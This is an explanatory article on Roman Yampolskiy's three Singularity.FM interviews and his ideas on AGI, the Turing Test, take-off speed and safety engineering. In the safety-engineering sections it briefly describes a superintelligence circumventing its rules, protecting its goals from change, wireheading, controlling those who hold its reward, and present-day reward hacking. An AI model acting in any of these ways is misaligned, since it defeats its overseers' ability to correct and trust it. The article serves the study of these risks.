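# Roman Yampolskiy's interviews on Nikola Danaylov's Singularity.FM podcast

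## The three interviews and what is known of them

Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who studies the safety of artificial intelligence. Between 2013 and 2018 he gave three long interviews to Nikola Danaylov, a Toronto podcaster who also goes by "Socrates", on the show now called Singularity.FM. Yampolskiy has since become a prominent defender of the view that humans cannot keep control of an AI much smarter than they are, but the interviews took place before most people had heard of him or the problem.

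### AGI, superintelligence and the singularity

The AI of 2013 was narrow. A chess program, for example, could beat a grandmaster but do nothing else. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do the full range of intellectual work a human can, and superintelligence would far exceed humans in all or nearly all intellectual tasks. AGI might lead to superintelligence quickly, because designing AI is itself intellectual work. An AGI could help build its successor, that successor could build a better one, and each round might take less time than the one before.

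The technological singularity is a predicted point after which machine intelligence improves too fast for humans to foresee the results. According to a short history of the idea hosted by UC Riverside, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word in 1958 when recalling his talks with John von Neumann about "the ever accelerating progress of technology". People who expect a singularity disagree about its pace. A "soft" take-off would take years or decades, giving institutions some time to react, while a "hard" take-off might be over in days or hours.

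### Guest and host

Yampolskiy, born in 1979, comes from Riga, then part of the Soviet Union. He studied computer science at the Rochester Institute of Technology and finished a doctorate at the University at Buffalo in 2008, with a thesis on intrusion detection and behavioral biometrics. Behavioral biometrics recognizes people by how they act, such as how they type or move a mouse, instead of by a fingerprint or a face. He joined the University of Louisville's engineering school the same year and founded its cybersecurity laboratory.

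He moved from there to AI safety through research on gambling. In an April 2026 interview on *Triggernometry*, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he described his doctoral work as research on the safety of online casinos and named poker bots, programs that play in place of a human, as his first worry about AI. That work anticipated his later concern, since casinos have to guard against software that keeps getting better at passing for a person. By 2011 he was publishing on AI safety, a term that many credit him with coining. When he first came on the podcast, Danaylov (2013), in *Roman Yampolskiy*, introduced him as an alumnus of Singularity University's 2012 graduate program and a visiting fellow of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI well before universities or companies took much interest.

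Danaylov grew up in Bulgaria and moved to Canada in 1998, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Nikola Danaylov, M.A*. He studied politics and philosophy, earning a bachelor's degree from the University of Toronto and then a master's in political science from York University, where he wrote a research paper on security and machine intelligence. He launched the podcast in 2009 as Singularity 1 on 1. Singularity Weblog's *Nikola Danaylov Media Page* describes it as the world's first podcast on the singularity and AI, with more than 300 interviews and 7 million views and downloads. Danaylov attended the Singularity University program a year before Yampolskiy did.

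The archive in Singularity Weblog's *Singularity Podcast* includes interviews with Ray Kurzweil, the best-known proponent of the singularity, and Noam Chomsky, whose episode is titled "The Singularity is Science Fiction!". Other guests include novelists, a Zen master, bitcoin advocates and several people who plan to have their bodies frozen. Danaylov told ArnoldIT's *Singularity 1on1* (2016) that his blog aimed "to ask the tough questions" and get an audience arguing, and that he readily gave his own opinion but did not claim it was superior. His *Deconstructing Socrates and the Future of Singularity 1on1* (Danaylov, 2016) describes his mission as creating a symposium in which people give birth to their own ideas, and explains why he chose a long format, the reverse of a TED talk.

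An interviewer who works this way brings his own subjects, so the guest may not have raised every subject that Danaylov lists in his account of the episodes. The two men were also on friendly terms. Danaylov's publicity often repeats the nickname "the Larry King of the Singularity", after the American talk-show host, which comes from Yampolskiy's testimonial on Singularity Weblog.

### August 2013: a guest who brings balance

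Danaylov posted the first interview on 15 August 2013 under the title "Every Technology Has Both Negative and Positive Effects!". It runs about 65 minutes and is episode 116 in the numbered list on Singularity Weblog.

Danaylov's introduction presents Yampolskiy as a researcher with "a more holistic point of view" who stresses the perils of fast-moving technology as much as its promises. Danaylov adds that he wanted him on the show to "try and bring some balance to our views of the future". The remark makes most sense alongside the episodes released within three weeks of the interview, which had titles such as "Stop Resisting the Future!" and "Have Confidence To Reach Beyond!". A computer scientist who took the dangers seriously was a counterweight to these, though the title Danaylov chose for the interview is a very mild warning.

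Some of the subjects follow from an earlier interview. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, appeared in episode 109, titled "The Turing Test is a Joke!". Seven episodes later, Danaylov's list of subjects for Yampolskiy includes the Turing Test and why Yampolskiy disagrees with Minsky about the progress made in AI. One listener's testimonial says Danaylov often challenges guests with the views of previous ones, and he seems to have done so here. The list also includes Yampolskiy's love of the "brute force" approach to AI, which uses computing power to try very many possibilities instead of relying on insight, and the chances of a soft or hard take-off.

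The rest of the 2013 list is more biographical and literary:

- Growing up behind the Iron Curtain, which the two men had in common, one in Soviet Latvia and the other in Bulgaria, along with Yampolskiy's personal motivation and goals.
- Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules under which a robot may not harm a human, must obey orders and must protect itself, in that order of priority.
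- Hugo de Garis, a former computer science professor, and his "Artilect War", a future conflict between people who want to build godlike machine intellects and people who consider them a threat to human existence, as the Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* explains it.
- Samuel Butler, the Victorian novelist who imagined machines evolving as living things do, and Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people with homemade bombs in a campaign against industrial society.

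Butler and Kaczynski may well have been Danaylov's idea, since he later published an essay on each. The index of posts at Singularity Weblog (2026) describes Butler as someone who foresaw intelligent machines over a century ago and includes the question of whether Kaczynski was only a terrorist or had also seen the singularity coming.

Danaylov mentions Yampolskiy's book *Artificial Superintelligence: A Futuristic Approach* as upcoming, and it came out nearly two years after this conversation. His biography of Yampolskiy is slightly out of date. It lists research interests from behavioral biometrics and digital forensics to neural networks and games, but doesn't mention AI safety, although Yampolskiy had been publishing on that subject for about two years.

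### September 2015: John Connor, but better

Danaylov posted the second interview, *Roman Yampolskiy on Artificial Superintelligence* (Danaylov, 2015), on 7 September 2015. It runs for one hour and is episode 177 on Singularity Weblog's list. The tone of the post's opening paragraph has changed. It no longer mentions balance, and it divides people into those who "philosophize and debate" about the dangers of AI and those who do the work. Danaylov writes that if AI turns out like the Terminator, Yampolskiy may turn out to be like John Connor, who leads the human resistance against the machines in the *Terminator* films, "but better", because Yampolskiy fights with computer science and code instead of guns. Danaylov adds that whether the comparison holds, and whether Yampolskiy will succeed, "is to be seen".

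Within two years, Danaylov went from describing Yampolskiy as a moderating voice to describing him as a possible savior. Both descriptions are Danaylov's, so they don't show that Yampolskiy's own views changed. Public opinion had shifted a good deal in between. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*, a book arguing that a superintelligent machine could end human history, and famous people outside the field, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, had begun to warn about AI in the press. The 2015 list reflects both developments. One item covers expert advice versus celebrity endorsements, and another covers how Yampolskiy differs from Bostrom, though Danaylov does not record the differences.

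The occasion was again the book, this time a real one. Yampolskiy's *Artificial Superintelligence* (2015) had come out in June, and the publisher's description offers it as "a foundational text for the new science of AI safety engineering". A good part of the conversation seems to have gone through its vocabulary:

| Term in the 2015 list | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Intellectology | Yampolskiy's name for a proposed field that would study the forms and limits of intelligence, with AI as one branch |
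| AI-complete | Said of a problem so general that a machine solving it could solve every problem in AI |
| Singularity paradox | The worry that a superintelligent machine could still lack common sense |
| Wireheading | An agent obtaining its reward signal directly instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage |

Brute force came up again, this time as "the beauty of brute force algorithm". Danaylov's list of topics also includes slowing down the path to the singularity, and why machine ethics and robot rights are misguided and AGI research is unethical. It describes crowdfunding as "potato salad – yes; superintelligence – not so much", most likely a joke about the man who in 2014 asked people online for $10 to make a potato salad and received about $55,000. The last two topics are Yampolskiy's definition of humanity, and theology and superintelligence. Danaylov gives no further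 detail on either.

The biography had caught up by this point. Yampolskiy now had tenure and a role as research advisor to MIRI, and AI safety stood among his research areas. (It stood first, but the list is alphabetical.)

### August 2018: AI in the news

The third and longest interview, at 80 minutes, is "Roman Yampolskiy on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security", which Danaylov posted on 31 August 2018. It is episode 226 on Singularity Weblog's list. The physicist Max Tegmark had appeared in episode 224 to discuss his book on AI and the human future, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, followed Yampolskiy in episode 227. In 2013 Yampolskiy had been there to offset the enthusiasts, and by 2018 other guests were doing the same.

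Danaylov (2018), *Roman Yampolskiy on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security*, repeats the John Connor paragraph almost unaltered, with "second interview" changed to "third". The repetition is weak evidence of what the host thought in 2018, since he may have pasted the paragraph in. The list of subjects is a better guide because he wrote it afresh, and it is quite different from the earlier two. It leaves out the singularity and superintelligence and instead includes AI in the media, the rise of interest in AI safety and ethics, technological unemployment, the difference between machine learning and deep learning, and why "we're all living in our own bubbles".

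Several items concern accidents and what to do about them. Danaylov lists the possibility of "a 9.11 type of an AI event", presumably a single disaster large enough to change policy overnight, and the need for an AI emergency task force. He also lists human stupidity and artificial stupidity, which is a proposal to limit a machine's abilities on purpose. Another item is why progress amounts at best to "safer" AI and not "safe" AI, which is closer to Yampolskiy's later position than anything else in the three lists. The item on technology and AI as a "magnifying mirror" is a favorite theme of Danaylov's, who later published an essay under nearly that title.

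The accompanying book, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security*, is a collection that Yampolskiy edited, with contributions from many researchers, unlike the 2015 book. That he could fill such a volume is a sign of how the field had grown since 2013. Another podcast, Economics Detective (2018), interviewed him six weeks before Danaylov posted his interview and described the book as forthcoming. Yampolskiy's list of research interests had shrunk to four (AI safety, AI, behavioral biometrics and cybersecurity), and he was no longer a research advisor to MIRI.

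### The limits of the record

Danaylov appears to have interviewed Yampolskiy only three times. The Singularity Weblog index, which runs to 10 July 2026, lists no later interview. The site's tag page for Yampolskiy lists only the 2013 and 2018 episodes; the 2015 interview is tagged "Artificial Superintelligence" instead.

Danaylov posted audio and video of every conversation but no transcript, so the public written record consists of his show notes, which list each episode's subjects in a paragraph or so. By contrast, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* gives the whole of a 2024 conversation, with timestamps. Most entries in Danaylov's notes only name a subject. Those that begin with "why" attribute a position to Yampolskiy (why he loves brute force, why machine ethics is misguided), but in Danaylov's words and without the reasons. Yampolskiy's papers and books from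 the same years are a better record of what he thought about these matters at the time.

Danaylov doesn't present the lists as complete. He introduces each with "such as" and ends the first two with an ellipsis, so the absence of a subject proves little. Two ideas central to Yampolskiy's work are absent. The notes don't mention boxing, the practice of keeping an AI in an isolated environment with restricted outside contact, and they don't mention uncontrollability by name. However, the web address of the 2013 page contains the words "leakproofing the singularity", which come from the title of Yampolskiy's 2012 paper on confining AI. Danaylov evidently had that paper in mind when he set up the page, but finding out whether he asked about it would require listening to the 65-minute recording.

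## How he expected human-level AI to arrive

The 2013 notes mention Yampolskiy's love of brute force and his disagreement with Marvin Minsky about how well the field was doing. Both bear on what AI needed in order to improve.

### The disagreement with Minsky

Minsky had been on the podcast five weeks before Yampolskiy. Minsky thought progress in AI had stalled (Danaylov, 2013, *Marvin Minsky on AI*), and 33rd Square's *Marvin Minsky Calls the Turing Test a Joke* (2013) reports that he blamed a shortage of jobs for bright young researchers. He also held the field to a high standard, recalling in NOVA's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, an interview from November 2010, that the founders of AI had wanted "to build something that could do everything we do". He spent his later years trying to give machines common sense.

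Yampolskiy looked at milestones instead. A timeline in Yampolskiy (2016) includes computers learning to play checkers perfectly in 2007, IBM's Watson beating the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and Google launching its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts behind its search engine, in 2012. He thought Watson could master any domain of knowledge and that the Knowledge Graph was probably the first step toward true AI. He overrated both, since today's leading systems are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text and descend from neither. But he was right on the main point, that AI had not stalled in 2013. Neural networks had started to beat older methods at recognizing images the year before.

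The two men were closer on common sense. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *AI Safety, Possible Minds, and Simulated Worlds* (2018), published six weeks before his third conversation with Danaylov, Yampolskiy illustrated the singularity paradox with a superintelligence that had less common sense about orders than a four-year-old. This worried him because he expected the machine to be powerful anyway.

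### Brute force and its limit

In *Efficiency Theory*, Yampolskiy (2011) calls it "amazing and underappreciated" that brute force, the simplest algorithm, gives exact answers to the hardest computational problems, when more sophisticated methods often give only approximations. He defines intelligence as the ability to design algorithms that are more efficient than brute force, and general intelligence as the ability to do this for many kinds of problems.

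Brute force could in theory produce such a system. A program is a string of bits, so a computer can list all programs up to a given length and try each one. Marcus Hutter had already formalized this idea in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. His procedure limits the length of programs and the number of steps each can run. It searches through all proofs up to a certain length and keeps the programs that provably never overestimate their future reward. At every turn it runs all of these and takes the action proposed by the program with the highest reward estimate. Roughly speaking, the procedure can solve any AI problem that some program within the limits can solve, without anyone having to understand how intelligence works.

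The trouble is that there are 2^n programs of n bits, so each added bit doubles the work. Suppose a computer could test 10^18 programs a second. This is generous, because the fastest supercomputers do around 10^18 arithmetic operations a second and testing one program takes many operations.

| Program length | Number of programs | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 60 bits | 1.2 × 10^18 | About one second |
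| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | Two weeks |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40,000 years |
| 120 bits | 1.3 × 10^36 | 42 billion years |

A hundred bits is about twelve characters of text, and no one expects a program for general intelligence to be that short. Faster hardware barely helps, since a computer a thousand times faster could search programs only ten bits longer in the same time. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel concludes that a practical system would keep the outline of Hutter's scheme but replace the exhaustive search with a search guided by rules of thumb that work well on the problems it faces.

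Yampolskiy reached a similar result in his own *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018), which began as an April Fools' joke. In 2016 he posted that Google was laying off programmers because its software would now evolve by itself, and several journalists asked him for interviews. He then looked into why nobody evolved software. Evolutionary algorithms make random changes to programs, keep the ones that score best and repeat. One project he examined needed 5,700 generations to produce a program that printed "hi", and over six million for one that printed "I love all humans". He found that most improvements in the field came from using more computing power to search more possibilities, much as one would expect from random search.

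He thought lack of computing power was a very likely explanation. He cited an estimate by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that simulating a billion years of nervous-system evolution within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second. Even the low figure is ten trillion times the speed in the table. That figure may also be too low, because evolution could have needed a great deal of luck to produce intelligent life. We would find ourselves on a planet where it succeeded, no matter how rarely that happens.

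Researchers have since made program evolution work by changing how the programs mutate. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has a language model propose each change, so the changes reflect what the model learned from human-written code. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* used AlphaEvolve to find programs that model how people and animals learn, stopping each run after 100,000 steps. Luck still matters in this kind of search. Only four of 140 runs of FunSearch, an earlier system described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, found the record solution to one especially hard problem.

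A result from July 2026 illustrates the same point. An AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra about when a polynomial map can be reversed. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to check but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

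All this counts against brute force in the strict sense. Danaylov's notes don't record which sense Yampolskiy had in mind, and he may have meant more loosely that large amounts of computation can replace much of the insight people expect to need. That claim has held up far better, since today's models depend on enormous amounts of computation. It also fits his dispute with Minsky, because a shortage of bright young researchers matters less if faster computers can partly make up for it.

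Yampolskiy told the Future of Life Institute in 2018 that copying the brain was the best practical route to a capable AGI, because copying answers is easier than working them out. He doubted that it would be safe, since people can copy a design without understanding it. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Roman Yampolskiy on the Outer Limits of AI*, he said that simulating neurons, evolving software and designing it from scratch would lead to very different kinds of mind. Today's language models don't quite fit any of these routes. Their networks are only loosely modeled on the brain, and they mostly copy what people have written.

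### The Turing Test and AI-completeness

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he found "too meaningless" to discuss, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*. In the usual version, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Yampolskiy built a theory on the test, though Minsky called it a joke.

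The theory gives an exact meaning to "AI-complete", using the idea of a "complete" problem from computer science. Yampolskiy (2013), in *Turing Test as a Defining Feature of AI-Completeness*, does this in three steps:

1. Imagine a "human oracle", a function that takes any text as input and can do whatever any human mind can do with it. An AI problem is one that this oracle can solve.
2. One problem reduces to another if a fast procedure can restate every case of the first as a case of the second. Anything that solves the second then solves the first as well. "Fast" means in polynomial time, so that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.
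3. A problem is AI-complete if it is an AI problem and every other AI problem reduces to it.

The Turing Test meets the first condition because people can pass it, and the second because the judge may ask anything. For example, the judge can type in a Latvian contract and ask for it in English, and a reply good enough to pass is itself the translation. The judge can pose any other problem that fits into text, so a machine that could always pass could solve them all.

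A companion paper, *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, sorts other problems by the same method. Answering questions is AI-complete, but only if a question can refer back to earlier ones, since Watson could already handle many that stood alone. Chess is not AI-complete, because a starting position can't hold enough information to encode an arbitrary question. Programming is "AI-hard", meaning at least as hard as an AI-complete problem. A machine that could write any program could write one that answers as an average person would, but some programming tasks may be beyond every human. According to the paper, no program could yet turn a plain description into working code outside narrow domains, though AI models now do this routinely.

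The argument assumes that the judge can think of hard questions and recognize good answers, which is why Yampolskiy spoke in 2018 of an "unrestricted" test with a judge who understands how AI works. It also assumes that the test is long and varied enough that a machine can't get by on prepared replies. He granted that an infinite table of replies could pass in theory, but thought the idea made no sense in practice. A table covering every possible 100-character message made of 26 letters and a space would need about 10^143 entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

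A further difficulty is that the oracle in the proof combines the abilities of everyone alive, while the machine in an ordinary test only has to pass for one person. Most people can't read Latvian, so the most convincing reply to the contract would be to apologize for not understanding it. Yampolskiy himself said in 2018 that the machine would have to be as stupid as a human as well as equally smart, with the same mistakes and biases. Imitating an average person that well would be remarkable, but it wouldn't require solving every problem that experts can solve. The proof therefore seems to need a much harder test than people usually have in mind.

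Experience since then suggests that the distinction matters. Chatbots can now pass for human in a short chat with an untrained judge, but they can't do everything people do at a computer. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues reported in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025) that the best agent managed 2.5%. Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Fable model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). That is very fast progress, but the model still falls short of the professional standard on most projects.

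### Take-off speed and dates

Danaylov's notes don't record whether Yampolskiy thought a soft or hard take-off was more likely. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* gives two reasons why it might be soft: the hardware might not be powerful enough for the learning algorithm, or the AI might have to learn from real-world events that happen at their own pace. Warning time matters most for safety. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that in a hard take-off, people would have to prepare every safety measure in advance, without trial and error.

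Yampolskiy's fondness for brute force would seem to favor a soft take-off. If progress depends mainly on computing power, an AGI has to wait for more chips to improve itself, whereas with better algorithms it could improve overnight on the machines it already has. His one known comment on take-off speed leans slightly toward a hard one. Reducing Suffering published a graph comparing people's views on take-off with their years of work on commercial software, in which the more experienced tended to expect a soft one. Yampolskiy replied that being too close to something can hide the big picture, and that Uber drivers he had asked weren't worried about self-driving cars either. He evidently gave programmers' experience little weight, but he stopped well short of predicting a hard take-off.

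He was also noncommittal about dates at first. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a 2015 survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy, starts from the view of many researchers that AGI would arrive in 20 to 100 years. In 2018 he told the Future of Life Institute that his arguments would hold equally for 20, 50 or 100 years. If superintelligence was a century away, he said, learning to control it would probably take even longer, so the work should have started 50 years earlier. This is a reasonable case for starting early, but it depends on a guess about how long the safety work would take.

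In his 2024 conversation with Lex Fridman, he was more specific and cited prediction-market forecasts of AGI in 2026. At the end of 2026, that date looks too early if AGI means the full range of intellectual work, given the freelance projects that AI still fails. Many people would have found it absurd in 2013, but it no longer looks that way.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has also provided some evidence on speed. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. This is an early form of the feedback that both take-off scenarios assume, but it is happening over months and years. The estimate covers only one company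 and doesn't rule out a much faster phase later.

### Technological unemployment

One of the subjects Danaylov listed in 2018 was technological unemployment, the loss of jobs to machines. In Business Today's *Interview with Roman Yampolskiy* in 2017, Yampolskiy named it first when asked for the most important issue of the next ten years. He also thought it was a good way to introduce people to AI safety. He told the Future of Life Institute that jobs and basic income are easy to understand and lead naturally to the harder questions about superintelligence.

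In 2025 he made the far more extreme forecast that AI could leave 99% of workers unemployed by 2030. Call centers are a good place to look for early signs, since chatbots can do much of the same work. Revelio Labs found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of chatbots, though that doesn't prove they caused it. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, so they weren't unemployed, though they usually earned less.

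A fall of about 5% in nearly three years, in one of the most exposed occupations, is far too slow to lead to 99% unemployment by 2030. The forecast seems less strange as a prediction of what AI will be able to do. AI performance on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, and a few more years of similar progress could put most computer work within AI's reach. Even then, employers would have to trust the systems and reorganize around them, and many jobs also involve physical tasks. For 99% of workers to be unemployed by 2030, nearly all of this would have to happen within about four years, and displaced workers would have to find almost no other work.

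## Safety engineering in place of machine ethics

Yampolskiy wanted safety work to start long before AGI arrived, but he thought most of the people already writing about it had picked the wrong subject. Danaylov's 2015 notes include an item on why machine ethics and robot rights are misguided and AGI research is unethical, and Yampolskiy's earlier papers give the reasoning behind it. In *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, a 2011 conference paper, he rejected letting machines make ethical decisions or have rights. He expanded the paper with Joshua Fox, a research associate at the institute later renamed MIRI, into *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, which contains the full argument.

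### Why moral rules don't make a machine safe

Machine ethics is the study of how to build ethical behavior, or a way of working out what is ethical, into AI systems. Yampolskiy and Fox complain that most of its papers argue over which school of ethics to program, such as Kantian or utilitarian, and consider only machines about as intelligent as people or less so. Their own concern is with much smarter machines, and they argue as follows:

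1. Rules have gaps. No list covers every situation, and rules can interact in ways that nobody foresaw. Asimov's laws fail in story after story, though Yampolskiy and Fox warn against treating plots as predictions.
2. A machine smarter than its makers can find the gaps and get around the rules.
3. Knowing what people consider right is different from wanting to do it. A machine could pass a "moral Turing Test" by predicting human answers to moral questions and still have no motive to act on them.
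4. Law and trade won't restrain it. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people could live alongside far more capable robots if the robots respected property rights. Yampolskiy and Fox reply that a superintelligence could escape punishment and would need nothing that humans could offer in exchange.
5. Intelligence doesn't bring good values with it. A machine can be extremely good at pursuing any goal at all. It would also protect that goal from change, since changing it would make the goal less likely to be achieved.

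They conclude that the machine must have the right goals from the beginning. Those goals must also cover the whole range of human values, because a machine that maximized only happiness might wire electrodes into everyone's pleasure centers.

This is a good argument against relying on rules that a machine is not motivated to follow. But the conclusion still depends on ethics, since someone has to decide what humans value. Yampolskiy and Fox describe human values as a complex and inconsistent mixture and say that no single code could satisfy everyone, yet they blame machine ethicists for getting stuck in these same disputes. Their list of existing machine ethics proposals even includes Friendly AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of an AI that looks out for humanity's interests, which is close to what they recommend.

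### The defense of machine ethics

Lucas Perry, who interviewed Yampolskiy for the Future of Life Institute in 2018, made a similar objection. Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would carry out the ethics of whoever gave it orders, so people would have to face the moral questions eventually. Yampolskiy answered that philosophers had failed for millennia to settle them. He also feared that an AI doing its own moral reasoning might decide that the best way to prevent human suffering was to have no humans. But he admitted that he had no solution of his own.

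Machine ethicists also defend their field on more practical grounds. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), by Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, Susan and Michael Anderson point out that machines already act on their own in ways that matter ethically. Byford adds that a self-driving car often can't wait for a human decision.

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, distinguish machines that are merely safe from machines that represent ethics explicitly. A cash machine that always pays out the right amount acts honestly without any concept of honesty. A car that swerves into the lane with fewer pedestrians because this maximizes total happiness is applying a crude moral theory. They respond to the lack of agreement in ethics by arguing that people agree about a great deal, and that medicine and war already have widely accepted principles.

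Safety rules alone can also leave a machine unable to decide what to do. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a delivery robot on a bridge that must normally avoid pushing anyone off. When someone is drowning, the robot can attempt a rescue only by risking pushing someone else off the bridge. A rule against pushing people doesn't determine whether the robot should take that risk, so it needs a way to rank its reasons.

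*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) is closer to Yampolskiy's position. It compares AI safety measures to seat belts, which don't need to understand ethics to protect people. The comparison works well for a device with one job but less well for an AGI, which could take over jobs in which people now make moral decisions.

The machine ethicists seem right about machines such as care robots and self-driving cars. A care robot should consider what its patient values, and Yampolskiy's fears about superintelligence are no reason to prevent that. But the ethicists can't rebut him with these examples, because a self-driving car can't rewrite its own goals or outwit its makers.

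### What engineers would have to prove

Yampolskiy and Fox propose replacing machine ethics with a discipline in which engineers define goals that help humanity and make sure the system keeps them as it improves itself. The "grand challenge" is to build a safety mechanism that still works after the system has redesigned itself for thousands of generations without human help. Ideally, each generation would produce a proof that it and any upgrade are safe, and outsiders could check that proof.

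The standard is so high because small risks add up. Suppose each upgrade has a 99% chance of being safe, and one failure would ruin everything. The chance that 1,000 upgrades are all safe is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. To raise that chance to 99%, each upgrade would need about a 99.999% chance of being safe.

In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy imagines a machine that is 99% accurate in judging changes to its own reward system. He concludes that it would go wrong as soon as someone turned it on, because it makes trillions of decisions a second. That is an exaggeration, since few of those decisions would be about changing itself.

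Löb's theorem also limits what can be proved. If a formal system strong enough to reason about its own proofs can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can already prove P. If the system could prove this for a falsehood such as 0 = 1, it would also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true.

This matters when an AI builds a successor that will take any action it can prove safe, using the same formal system. To approve the successor in advance, the AI would want to prove that every action the system proves safe is safe, but the theorem rules out that kind of general guarantee. Yampolskiy and Fox say only that the theorem "may" make proofs of safety impossible. Their caution is justified because engineers can still prove particular facts about a particular program, such as that it never alters a certain file.

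Even a valid proof shows only that a program meets its specification. Yampolskiy told the Future of Life Institute that engineers could produce such proofs for critical software, such as a spacecraft's, at some expense. He knew of little or no success with systems that learn and change in new surroundings, where nobody can specify the right behavior in advance. A proof that an AGI was safe would therefore be only as good as its definition of "safe", and defining that term reopens the arguments about human values.

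Confinement might allow more time for this work. Yampolskiy's 2012 paper *Leakproofing the singularity* offered it as a way to delay harm while humanity benefited from the AI, not as a permanent solution.

Intellectology, the broader science he proposed in *The Universe of Minds* (2014), could also help. Its researchers would study, among other things, how well a less intelligent mind can evaluate a more intelligent one, as human engineers would have to do with a superintelligence.

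The Bayesian Investor blog reviewed Yampolskiy's 2015 book, *Artificial Superintelligence*, three weeks before his second interview with Danaylov and found it weak on engineering. The reviewer had hoped to learn which software approaches were most likely to work and doubted that Yampolskiy had experience writing useful code. As an example, the reviewer cited his claim that AIs would shrink their source code to run faster. Shorter programs are often slower, because a longer program can store answers in advance instead of computing them.

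The reviewer also rejected the idea that AIs might need humans' psychokinetic abilities. This is slightly unfair to Yampolskiy, who had included the idea in a survey of other people's proposals. In *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (2012), he called the general hope that machines will need us "highly speculative", though he cited the psychokinesis experiments without expressing doubt about them. The complaint about engineering is more serious, because Yampolskiy and Fox set a standard of proof but admit that nobody knew how to meet it.

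### The singularity paradox and wireheading

Yampolskiy illustrated the singularity paradox, in which a superintelligence lacks common sense, by imagining scientists who order a machine to make all people happy. Killing everyone would technically satisfy the order, because no unhappy people would be left. Surgery that fixes a permanent smile on every face might also satisfy it. The machine would choose whichever method required the fewest resources.

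He suggested that a new, unambiguous language might help, but he also thought that longer and more formal orders would leave more room for mistakes. Language models have since made the paradox look less likely in its original form, because they can explain why nobody who asks for happiness wants forced surgery. The problem of the moral Turing Test remains, because a machine can understand what people mean and still pursue something else.

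Wireheading is one way this could happen. The name comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate the reward area of their own brains, and neglected food and water. Doug Lenat designed the program Eurisko to make discoveries by changing its own rules, and it had a similar fault. It rated each rule by how often the rule contributed to a good result. One rule earned a very high rating without discovering anything, because all it did was find highly rated rules and add itself to the list of rules that had proposed them.

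A wireheaded machine may be useless, as Eurisko's rule was, but a more capable one could be dangerous because it would have a reason to control the people who control its reward.

Several researchers thought that advanced AI would avoid wireheading. For instance, an agent that really wants to win chess games would see that changing its win counter doesn't win any. Yampolskiy objected that such an agent might still damage its goals by misjudging the effects of a change. A simpler problem is that training may never give the agent the intended goal. In 2013 Yampolskiy described examples of wireheading in machines as very rare. Researchers now often see AI models exploit faults in how they are scored, a broader problem known as reward hacking.

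### Robot rights

Yampolskiy and Fox say that a machine shouldn't have rights unless it has the traits that give humans moral status, and that engineers should avoid building those traits in. They think machines should be tools that feel no pain and have no desire for freedom. They also worry that, because software is easy to copy, giving every copy a vote would let whoever made the most copies win any election.

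The worry about copying justifies caution about voting rights, but it doesn't justify cruelty. A country could protect a million copies from suffering without letting any of them vote. Formosa and Ryan add that simple robots could keep serving people even if some advanced ones deserved better treatment.

A larger difficulty is that engineers may not be able to choose to leave experience out. In his wireheading paper, Yampolskiy wrote that he knew of no way to make a computer feel pleasure or pain as humans do. In 2018 he told the Future of Life Institute that experience was an unavoidable side effect of certain complex computations, and that people should take care to avoid very painful ones. If his 2018 view was right, a machine built purely as a tool might still have experiences, and the question of its rights would return.

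### Is AGI research unethical?

Danaylov's wording is broader than the paper's claim. Yampolskiy and Fox object to AGI research "without careful safety design in advance". They accept narrow AI and want more research on making AGI safe. Danaylov may have shortened the claim, or Yampolskiy may have taken a stronger position by 2015.

Yampolskiy and Fox's main argument is that an AGI could endanger humans by improving itself until it outcompeted them at everything, then using up resources they need to survive. Society already restricts research that threatens outsiders, such as work on biological weapons. They also cite the Asilomar conference, which set safety rules for genetic engineering in the 1970s that scientists have largely followed.

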